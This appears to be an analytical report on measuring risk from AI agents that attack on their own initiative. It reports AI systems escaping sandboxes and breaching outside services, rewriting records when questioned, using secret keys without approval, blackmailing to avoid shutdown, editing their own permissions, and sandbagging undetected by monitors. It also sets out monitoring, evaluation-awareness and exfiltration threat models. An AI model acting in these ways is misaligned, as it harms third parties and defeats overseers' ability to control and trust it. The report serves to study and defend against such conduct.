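The developer usually has the best evidence, because it can match the attack to its own records. Even so, OpenAI took a week after the last significant activity at Hugging Face to recognise that the agents were its own. Its September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. This is sensible, because an agent in the UK institute's tests rewrote earlier records when people questioned its work.

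### Safeguards at three stages

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes four layers of protection it relies on as a model moves from training to public release: alignment, security and isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. The table shows how the importance of each layer changes with the stage. It draws on OpenAI's text and on a fuller account in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

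| | Research | Internal use | External release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Researchers, in isolated environments | Employees, for everyday work | Customers |
| What it can reach | No live internet during training | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Whatever customers connect it to |
| Main protections | Isolation and monitoring | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

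A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls on research. First, the models being researched have not finished their safety training and reviews. Second, researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. Third, during training, models take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

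A model that may start harm itself can be dangerous before any customer has seen it, because it may be least supervised then. If the only danger were a malicious user, the model would be nearly safe in the laboratory as long as nobody stole it, and would become more dangerous as more people could use it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the danger before release to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers.

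### Misuse safeguards inside a developer

Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not have stopped the film fan's agent, but it can still help if the model also learns to decline harmful steps, as the agent that refused to join the Hugging Face attack did. Refusals are least dependable in research, where models have been tested least. A model there may not have finished this training, and Transformer notes that evaluators often use "helpful-only" versions without the public model's guardrails.

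Classifiers carry over better, because a classifier that examines an agent's actions can block an attack regardless of who intended it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI applies the same cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers to employees as to the public. OpenAI also expects employees who use its coding agent to run a tool that refers risky actions to the user for a decision. This tool would help when a well-meaning employee's agent chooses a harmful shortcut.

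Developers sometimes turn classifiers off, as OpenAI did for its July test. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had meant the models to stay inside a sandbox. When the sandbox failed, there was no classifier as a backup.

Identity checks help little during training. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations for government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models in their own software. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that a small minority of developers intentionally break its rules. OpenAI now also reserves some abilities in cyber defence and biology for vetted specialists. But a researcher who starts a training run is already a trusted employee, so checking that researcher's identity would not detect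 what the model then did.

The check would still be useful against a malicious insider, one of the dangers that Transformer describes. Control Room requires a research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run. This adds a check on what a job may do to the check on who started it. Neither check fully protects against stolen credentials. An analyst told IT Brew that criminals can hijack a verified user's login, and agents have used exposed or stolen login details in the same way.

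A developer can remove a malicious customer by banning the account, as Anthropic did with the spies of GTG-1002. When harm begins in training, there is no customer to ban. Even after release, closing the film fan's account would punish someone who had done nothing wrong and leave every other copy of the booking agent running, so the developer would have to change the agent.

The methods that companies use to find such customers are more useful than the ban. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related interactions, whereas existing safeguards judge each request separately. A developer could likewise look for patterns across its own training runs. For example, thousands of odd folder names in OpenAI's software store together amounted to a message board, though any one of them meant little.

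Staged release gives a model to a few trusted users before everyone else, so that defenders can prepare. It can't prevent harm that happens before the first stage.

The approach is more useful if the stages begin inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and that the company paused access. In one example, described by the publication Transformer, the model had been told to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and published them. The limited trial revealed the problem before the model was used more widely, but it did not prevent the model from reaching the internet.

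None of the five misuse safeguards is sufficient in research, so OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring there. When it replayed the July attack with its newer monitoring, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the newer monitoring after studying that attack.

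On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection had improved since July, but the response was still too slow. Isolation has also proved hard to perfect. Business Standard reports that OpenAI set its own agents to attack the few connections its training systems still had to outside services, and that they found weaknesses in almost every one.

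### Defences that work against either attacker

Victims can use many of the same defences whether a person or an AI system started the attack. AI agents got into Hugging Face through exposed login details and software flaws, which human attackers also exploit. Replacing exposed login details, repairing known flaws and limiting what each account can reach would hinder both. Breakthrough Journal rightly argues that new risks often call for familiar remedies. Outside computing, a laboratory supplier that verifies its customers can refuse orders from an AI agent or a terrorist.

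These defences make attacks fail, so they don't depend on the attacker being afraid or identifiable. They reduce s in the expected-harm formula and sometimes a, since an agent looking for the easiest way to finish a task may give up on a well-protected target, though it may then turn to a weaker one. Victims also have to notice an intrusion before they can respond, and some of Claude's victims did not notice.

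A victim may need faster and larger defences when hundreds of agents attack together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Relying on models could become a problem if the attacker and defender are copies of the same model, because the defender may share the disposition that led to the attack. A company would be safer if at least some of its defences ran on a model from a different developer.

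## Whether uplift can be extended to an AI actor

Uplift trials are the best-developed way to measure misuse risk, so it would be useful to extend them to an AI system that attacks on its own initiative. An assessor could try to do this by removing the person, by treating the AI system as the one that gains, by using human uplift as an upper limit on what the system can do alone, or by returning to marginal risk for the world as a whole. To judge these attempts, we need p(A), the AI system's chance of success without human help, which many trials don't measure.

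The same invented figures will do for all four. The task is to break into a well-defended server.

| Who attempts the break-in | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Novice alone | 1% |
| Novice with the AI system | 80% |
| Expert alone | 80% |
| Expert with the AI system | 80% |
| AI system alone | 80% |

The novice matches the system's success rate by letting it do everything. The expert gains nothing because she and the system fail on the same fifth of servers. (If their failures were independent, at least one of them would get in 96% of the time.) The measured uplift would be 79 percentage points in a trial with novices and zero in a trial with experts.

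### Removing the person

The simplest change is to take the person out of both groups. One group is then the AI system and the other is nobody, and nobody breaks into no servers:

D = p(A) − 0 = 80 points

U = p(A) / 0, which is undefined

The difference is p(A) under another name, and it already has a better one, autonomous capability.

As in the imagined trial with film fans, the zero means only that there was no attacker, while p(A) is how often an attack succeeds once it has begun. The difference between them doesn't measure how often attacks begin.

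Researchers sometimes use an AI agent's own performance as a measure of uplift. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "uplift" risk, where a model helps an attacker, from "autonomy" risk, where it carries out the whole attack. To measure uplift, they had AI agents attempt hacking exercises in a sandbox, with no human participants. They reason that each exercise matches a skill an attacker needs, so a model with that skill could use it to help an attacker. This is plausible, but the score is only the AI's success rate on a short task, p(A), with no human success rate, p(H), to subtract from it.

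The score could also understate uplift. The agents solved exercises of low and medium difficulty but failed those that needed long plans, and they seldom recovered from a failed first attempt. A human attacker could supply the plan and notice the failure. The autonomy category also does not cover AI-initiated harm, because Liu and colleagues describe an autonomous attack as something that simplifies a malicious user's work.

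### Treating the AI system as the one that gains

Uplift compares somebody with and without an aid, and nothing in the arithmetic requires that somebody to be human. The AI system could take the person's place, and the aid could be a tool, money or human help. If T stands for the aid, uplift becomes:

p(A+T) − p(A)

If a stolen password raises the system's chance of getting into the server from 80% to 92%, the uplift is 12 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.15.

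CSIS comes close to this idea when it asks what a model can enable a particular actor, "or, in some cases, itself", to accomplish. It describes an attacker's expertise, money, materials and access as the rungs of a ladder, and the point at which a harm becomes feasible as a gate. A state has many more of these resources than a novice, and a model may supply some that an attacker lacks. When the model is itself the attacker, it brings much of the expertise but has to get the other resources from people or machines.

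How much an AI actor has to obtain depends on the field. CSIS judges that OpenAI's agents progressed through much of the range of hacking skill by themselves in July. In biology, it describes an August 2026 experiment in which AI models designed thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 viable viruses. The work required experts, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening, so CSIS doubts that either rogue agents or malicious novices will soon be able to make biological weapons.

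This kind of uplift can help a developer decide what to withhold. If laboratory access would add 60 percentage points to a system's chance of completing a dangerous task and a bigger computing budget would add two, the developer has more reason to restrict laboratory access. But these figures depend on what the system already has. A password is of little use without a network connection, and the reverse may also be true, so testing each aid separately could make both look harmless.

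What the measure can't show is whether the system would use any of this to attack. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, separates the two questions well. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The apparent opportunity was similar, but the rate of attacks differed by a factor of 30. (The higher rate that the institute reported later in September probably reflects a different set-up.)

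### Using human uplift as a ceiling

The most tempting proposal leaves the trials exactly as they are. A person who has an AI system can always stand aside and let it work, so the pair should do at least as well as the system alone:

p(H+A) ≥ p(A)

If this holds, the argument goes, a system that gives people little help can't be very dangerous by itself. A single set of trials would then cover both human attackers and AI-initiated harm, much as one set of tests seemed to be enough when models only answered questions.

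The expert in the table is a counterexample. She breaks into 80% of servers with or without the system, so uplift is zero, but the system alone also breaks into 80%. A developer who took zero uplift to mean the system was safe would release one that can carry out these attacks without a human.

The premise is not to blame, since 80% is at least 80%. The mistake is to use uplift as the ceiling when the premise provides a different one. Because p(H+A) is the same as p(H) + D, the most that follows is:

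p(A) ≤ p(H) + D

Low uplift is weak evidence about what an AI system can do alone unless the participants could do very little without it. If an expert succeeds 80% of the time without the system and gains nothing from using it, that result is still consistent with the system succeeding up to 80% of the time on its own.

Something similar may have happened in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the study of novices' biosecurity knowledge mentioned earlier. For one task, a virology design challenge, the researchers gave participants the published paper it was based on. Participants without LLMs scored 0.582 and those with LLMs scored 0.534, a difference too small to be significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already supplied much of what a model could have added. The comparison had other problems, including a missing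 piece of the instructions, but even a perfect version would not have measured how well the models could do alone.

Low uplift puts a low ceiling on p(A) if the people tested are novices and if adding a person never makes the system worse. Testing novices helps because when p(H) is close to zero, uplift and p(H+A) are nearly equal. The novice in the table goes from 1% to 80%, a gain too large to overlook. The largest public trials in biology do use novices, but there is evidence that a person sometimes makes the system worse.

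In Zhang and colleagues' study, LLMs working alone often outscored novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, LLMs alone scored 0.492 and novices with LLMs scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Treating the novices' score as the limit of what the models could do would have underestimated the models' score on the molecular biology test by about half.

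The participants' habits suggest that novices with LLMs sometimes scored below the best model alone because they overruled correct answers. About 83% of them tried to check the models' output, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with LLMs outscored the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211. Only ten people did the written tests. They could choose among several models, so where they scored lower, part of the gap might come from choosing a weaker one.

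Vaccaro and colleagues offer a "synergy ratio" that shows when the premise fails:

S = p(H+A) / max[p(H), p(A)]

A value of S above 1 means the pair does better than either the person or the system alone. In the two biology tests, where the models alone did better than the people alone, S is about 0.5 and 0.7. But computing S requires testing the AI system alone, and a developer that has done so already knows p(A) and doesn't need a ceiling on it.

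The ceiling would be most useful where nobody can run that test, as in a physical laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of the LLM group completed the core tasks, with novices doing the physical work and models advising them. The models could not have completed the tasks without someone to do that work. With a trained technician, the success rate might have been well above 5.2%, because lack of practice would no longer have held the work back. So the trial gives a ceiling only for what a system could do with novices as helpers.

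Uplift is also hard to extend to an AI agent because the agent and its copies can retry a task, while a trial counts what each participant achieves in the time allowed. If a system gets into a server on only 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of getting in at least once in 500 attempts. Repetition matters much less in a laboratory, where every attempt uses up materials and time.

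Lastly, the system might deliberately underperform during the trial. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers told it to underperform, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. Because Astra was following instructions, the finding doesn't show that it tends to underperform unprompted. But if a system did so of its own accord, the measured p(H+A) would be low, and the system would appear weak in a novice trial.

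### Counting the harm to the world as a whole

Marginal risk concerns the whole world, so it doesn't matter who starts the harm. CSIS phrases the evaluators' question as what additional risk a model creates "compared with the tools an actor already possesses". The quoted phrase implies an actor other than the model. Without it, the question covers both the ticket reseller and the booking agent.

For break-ins, and assuming that people attack as often as before, the number of extra successes in a year is roughly:

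n × [p(H+A) − p(H)] + r × o × q × p(A)

The first part covers human attackers, who make n attempts. The second part covers the AI system acting on its own initiative. The system performs r tasks a year. Its opportunity, o, is the share of those tasks in which a break-in is possible and would help, and its propensity, q, is the share of those opportunities in which it tries to break in.

Suppose that only experts attack, and that they make 50 attempts a year. Their uplift is zero, so the system adds nothing to the first part. Suppose also that the system performs a million tasks a year, that one in 1,000 offers an opportunity, and that the system takes one opportunity in 100. It then makes ten attempts a year and succeeds in eight. If it took only one opportunity in 10,000, it would succeed about once in 12 years. Uplift and p(A) are the same in both cases, so no trial of experts or novices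 would reveal the difference.

This is the only one of the four proposals that covers both kinds of actor, but it requires more evidence. An uplift trial can't measure q, because the researchers set the harmful aim and the participants pursue it. Nor can it measure o, which depends on what customers connect the system to and how hard their tasks are. The factors may also be correlated, since a more capable agent will notice more ways to break in, and an agent that expects to fail may not try. A complete account would subtract the attacks that the same system helps defenders stop.

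### How researchers assess propensity

In 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test separately for dangerous capabilities and for a model's propensity to use them for harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction. It treats propensity as necessary for estimating how likely a capability is to cause harm, and calls the science of evaluating both "nascent".

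*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried. By this definition, a model may be able to guide somebody through making a bioweapon and still refrain. The paper's other main claim is that tests that describe a situation to a model and grade its answer do not capture the safety of AI agents.

An experiment in *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives good support for that claim. Its threat model names the AI agent itself as the threat actor, and assumes that the agent is trying to finish its task and has no malice. Each scenario gives the agent a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one, both of which are supposed to complete the task. The harmful tool simulates a capability in hacking, biology, chemistry or self-proliferation. Since the agent needs no skill to use it, the test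 measures what the agent would do rather than what it can do.

The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to 12 messages that put it under growing pressure, for instance from a deadline or a threat to replace it. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it ever uses the harmful tool. OpenAI's o3 scored about 2% with no pressure, but the average across models under full pressure was 46.9%. When asked, the models agreed more than 99% of the time that the harmful tools were unsafe, so a questionnaire would have missed the problem.

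The scores also depended on what the tools were called. OpenAI's o4-mini used harmful tools in 15.8% of scenarios when their names sounded dangerous and in 59.3% when the names were bland, although the descriptions and warnings were the same. It would be wrong to use 46.9% as q in the formula, because the test conditions are extreme. The agent can only abandon the task or do harm, it has up to 156 turns in which to do harm, and one harmful act counts as a failure. However, OpenAI accidentally created similar conditions when it gave its agents hacking exercises that they could not solve.

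*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for covert misbehaviour, classifies a setting as a test of propensity only if the agent gets neither a long-term goal nor a hint about how to pursue one. It classifies other settings as tests of capability, because a test doesn't measure initiative if the researchers supply the aim. By this standard, many striking demonstrations of AI misbehaviour show what a model can do when somebody steers it towards misbehaving.

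Other researchers are trying to put propensities on a common scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a mathematical model that measures them alongside capabilities. More capability generally helps with a task, but a propensity such as caution can be too strong or too weak. The first four traits the paper covered were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds more traits, which researchers can use instructions to shift on a scale from −3 to +3. This work does not yet give a rate of unprompted attacks.

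Developers' own reports still cover capabilities more than propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, has a separate part for each, but the part on propensities contains only one test, of honesty.

OpenAI went much further with Astra, using 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, of a kind that a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. This is similar to the booking agent case, because the request was innocent and nobody had approved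 the method.

The monitor flagged neither model at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, zero cases in 54,218 tasks would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about one in 18,000. That would still allow up to about 55 cases in a million such tasks. The simulation is good evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol on ordinary office work, but much weaker evidence about the rare and serious acts that matter for weapons.

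### When models recognise the test

A propensity test relies on the model behaving the same way outside the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) checked whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families they compared, the newest model did best.

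There are also signs that models wonder, unprompted, whether they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a finding that a model's internal activity suggested it had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw Astra mention in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may not mention this in its reasoning.

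A model's ability to recognise tests can make its measured rate of misbehaviour too low or too high. Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation is real. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test. A measured rate of 0.1% would then mean 1% in real use, ten times as many attacks as the developer expected. If it instead misbehaves only when it recognises a test, the true rate could be zero.

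The evidence on which effect dominates is mixed:

- Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests made it more likely to misbehave in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work in which changing models' awareness shifted their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model.

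- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

- In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion had no consistent effect on outcomes overall. One model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, then decided that the test probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured.

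Some evaluators have concluded that they can't interpret their own results. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra mentioned being tested so often and Apollo had only three days to test it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

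High rates are open to the same doubt. The UK institute found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked outsiders only when it had rightly concluded that they were not real, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. But a model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if that belief is reliable, and Claude Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

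Developers can only partly control for models behaving differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol using only the tasks in which neither model showed signs of suspecting a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the models may have had suspicions they didn't write down. Real use provides a better check, but only after the model has had real opportunities to do harm.

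### Which extension keeps the meaning

Uplift is an actor's gain from some aid, so the term keeps its meaning for an AI actor only when the AI system is the one that gains. "The stolen password gave the agent an uplift of 12 points" is an odd sentence, but it is clear who gained and from what. "The agent has an uplift of 80 points" does not compare anyone's performance with and without aid. The 80 points measure the agent's autonomous capability, but readers may imagine a person who became more dangerous.

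The ceiling argument uses "uplift" in its ordinary sense, but its conclusion is about something else. Marginal risk for the world as a whole can be described without the word, except for the part that concerns people. For the server in the table, a developer could report that experts gained nothing, that novices gained 79 points, and that the system succeeds 80% of the time alone. The developer should also publish how often the system would try, along with the conditions of that test and how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

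## Other ways to describe an AI system as an actor

Success rates and attempt rates indicate how dangerous an AI system is, but a security team also needs to know what sort of attacker to look for. Several researchers have kept the usual methods of security analysis and changed only the actor. Apollo Research treats the AI system as an insider, like a dishonest employee. Bollinger and colleagues profile it as analysts profile hacking groups. Richard Ngo, in research he did at OpenAI, proposes treating people and AI systems that work together as a single actor.

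### The AI system as an insider

A firewall doesn't stop an insider, such as a company's accountant, from copying the payroll, because the insider already has access. Companies therefore limit employees to the access their jobs require, have two people approve large payments, and keep logs. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, urges the US government to adapt such measures to the AI models it deploys. The memo calls the risk from a model with privileged access and growing autonomy "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a human insider, since either could leak secrets, steal or commit sabotage.

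How well the label "insider" fits an AI system depends on the definition. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies personnel security to AI, defines a human insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. "Betrays" suggests disloyalty, which is hard to establish for software. The US definition that Apollo Research quotes is easier to apply because it covers harm that an insider does with authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency using it doesn't have to decide what a model intended.

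An agent can be an insider to one party and an outsider to another. The booking agent is an insider to the film fan because he trusted it with his account, but the cinema never gave it any special access. OpenAI's agents were insiders at OpenAI and intruders at Hugging Face. So the insider model is more useful to the organisation that runs an agent than to victims elsewhere.

AI companies may have the most to gain from describing AI systems as insiders. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week there, and people review about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is at most 0.0001% of the agents' activity. They warn that a misaligned agent could influence the training of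 its successor, or sabotage the tests that should reveal the successor's faults. Each generation could then inherit the misalignment of the last. This hypothetical form of insider sabotage has no close human equivalent, because employees don't build their own replacements.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would behave like malicious insiders. It gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that afternoon. The company's new strategy also conflicted with the model's goal, and nobody told the model to blackmail anyone.

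Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals could be enough to produce blackmail, which virtually disappeared when neither was present. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced but did not eliminate it.

These rates don't show how often office agents blackmail people. The researchers put the threat and the means of blackmail into a handful of emails and left the model few other ways to save itself. CSIS says more broadly that the most concerning behaviours appear only in deliberately constructed stress tests. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55.1% of runs) than when it wrote that it was in a test (6.5%). This suggests that suspicion of a test did not cause the blackmail, though it can't show what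 the model would do in a real company.

*I'm Sorry Dave* compares AI companies' funding of safety research to tobacco companies' sponsorship of research on smoking. Anthropic's experiment is a poor example of that problem because the company's own model tied for the highest rate.

A follow-up tested whether measures against human insiders would work on the models. *Can we steer AI models toward safer actions* explains that the researchers drew on situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances around a harmful act to make it less rewarding. They reused the blackmail scenario and added measures such as compliance bulletins and a channel for the agent to raise concerns. Gomez (2025), the paper on this experiment, reports that a channel guaranteeing a pause and an independent review cut the average blackmail rate across ten models from about 39% to about 1%.

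This is the best evidence that the insider model is more than an analogy, because a measure designed for employees greatly reduced the harm. But the channel may have worked so well because the original scenario offered few alternatives. Such a channel also helps only if agents use it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face hardly ever considered alerting a human.

### Motive, recruitment and dismissal

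Investigators who suspect an employee look for debts, grievances, ideology or someone with a hold over them. None of these has a clear counterpart in an AI agent. The blackmail can be explained by assuming only that the model was pursuing a goal and that the shutdown would have ended the pursuit, although it looks like resentment at being fired.

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that security staff struggle to identify valid warning signs even in people. It predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find because they will be better at learning to avoid detection. That may be true of very capable systems, but an employer can record everything an agent reads and writes, and can rerun its work many times with one detail changed, which it can't do with a human employee.

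A new model also has to be vetted on its test results alone, without the references or criminal record that a job applicant might have. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat" that arises from training without any outside adversary, and claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect it. This is true only because the paper defines the threat as agents that behave correctly in evaluations. Pistillo and colleagues warn, more usefully, that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

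An outsider can hijack an AI agent in seconds with instructions hidden on a web page, whereas a foreign intelligence service may spend months recruiting an employee. The agent may stop following the instructions when its task ends, unless it has saved them to its memory, while a human recruit can go on spying for years.

Dismissal is less effective against an agent, because its copies keep the same tendencies. Colleagues might report a dishonest accountant, but an agent's colleagues may be copies of it. In Anthropic's experiment, the prospect of dismissal also helped provoke the harm. A sensible employer would therefore revoke an agent's access before it can read about its replacement, as many companies already do with people.

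### A threat-actor profile for an AI system

Bollinger and colleagues wanted a description that depends less on knowing what is going on inside the attacker. They chose the Diamond Model, a framework from 2013 for analysing computer intrusions, which describes an attack in four parts:

- the adversary, who is behind the attack;
- the capability, meaning the skills and tools the attack uses;
- the infrastructure, such as the servers and accounts through which the attack runs;
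- the victim, meaning the people, organisations or systems it harms.

In the ticket reseller's case, these are the reseller, the code that exploits the flaw, the account and computers that run his agent, and the cinema. An analyst who knows one part can use it to look for the others. For example, the analyst may be able to find in the cinema's logs which computer the attack came from, and that computer's owner may know who rented it.

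Bollinger and colleagues chose the framework because security analysts already know it, it focuses on what an outsider can observe, and it still works when some parts are unknown. They believe they are the first to apply such a framework formally to a non-human threat actor. They apply it to their two threat models, the escaped agent and the agent that an institution has deployed.

The power-seeking agent works inside an AI company and learns that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. It obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside servers. It then pays for more computing power with rewards it earns by reporting software flaws. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere.

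The institutional agent manages military supplies for a defence ministry. It pursues efficiency so aggressively that it starts rerouting supplies and making purchases that its commanders did not intend, and it gives plausible explanations when asked. Six months later, a conflict reveals that important forward positions are short of supplies, and the ministry depends on the system too much to replace it quickly.

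| Part | Power-seeking agent | Institutional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An escaped model and its copies, which protect themselves in order to pursue their goals | An authorised system that is trying to succeed at its task |
| Capability | Coding, planning and evasion, all of which grow with computing power | Broad authority, convincing explanations and an institution that depends on it |
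| Infrastructure | Cloud servers, access to models, money and stored copies of its weights | The institution's own systems |
| Victim | The developer, then cloud providers and the public | The institution, then its suppliers and the public |

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not fully fit a power-seeking agent. Such an agent has no associates for investigators to trace, although its development history can partly substitute until it acquires its own infrastructure. Its intent is hard to infer because it comes from training rather than ideology. It might also gather in hours the resources that human attackers would need weeks to gather.

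The problems are worse for the institutional agent. There is no intrusion, because the institution gave the system access, and there may never be a distinct incident to investigate. The adversary, the infrastructure and the main victim are within one organisation, so an analyst gains little by tracing one to another. To decide whether the system has gone too far, the analyst must also judge what the institution wanted. Outsiders can still look for gradual changes in public records, such as purchases shifting towards fewer suppliers, but the insider model is a better guide for the institution itself.

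The Hugging Face attack, which came a month after the profile appeared, fits neither agent exactly. OpenAI's agents took control of outside systems, as the power-seeking agent does, but some of them agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, which is odd for an adversary whose profile emphasises self-preservation. The attack most closely matches a case that Bollinger and colleagues mention only as a transition, in which an authorised system begins to acquire outside resources without permission. They cited assessments that deployed systems could not yet do this on their own.

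### The Loss of Control Observatory

A profile of hypothetical agents needs checking against real ones. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is the main attempt to collect cases from ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory found the 698 incidents mentioned earlier, all on the social network X.

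The researchers began with 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and kept borderline ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and for which innocent explanations were less plausible. The researchers then merged duplicate reports among the 895 posts that scored at least 5, leaving 698 incidents.

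Many of the incidents resemble what the insider model predicts. One agent lost its access to a chat service and took over another agent's account to keep posting. Another edited a settings file to give itself permission to change files it was only supposed to read. When a third could not delete some files, it worked out a different way to delete them. Most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse, and none was catastrophic.

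The earlier figure of 0.4% is even less reliable as a rate of misbehaviour because the 183,420 posts had already been filtered for signs of scheming. Dividing by all 3.4 million posts gives about 0.02%, but the researchers had also selected those posts for their alarming words. Nobody knows how many uneventful tasks people never posted about, or how many incidents the victims never noticed.

The evidence for individual incidents also varies in strength. About 74% of them got the lowest score that counted, and only one scored as high as 8. Screenshots can be fake, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues did not contact everyone who posted one. Claude's scores agreed with a human consensus slightly better than two human experts agreed with each other, but this check used only 52 posts. Some cases may be ordinary errors rather than scheming, such as one in which a coding agent misread an instruction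 to clear a cache and wiped a user's entire drive.

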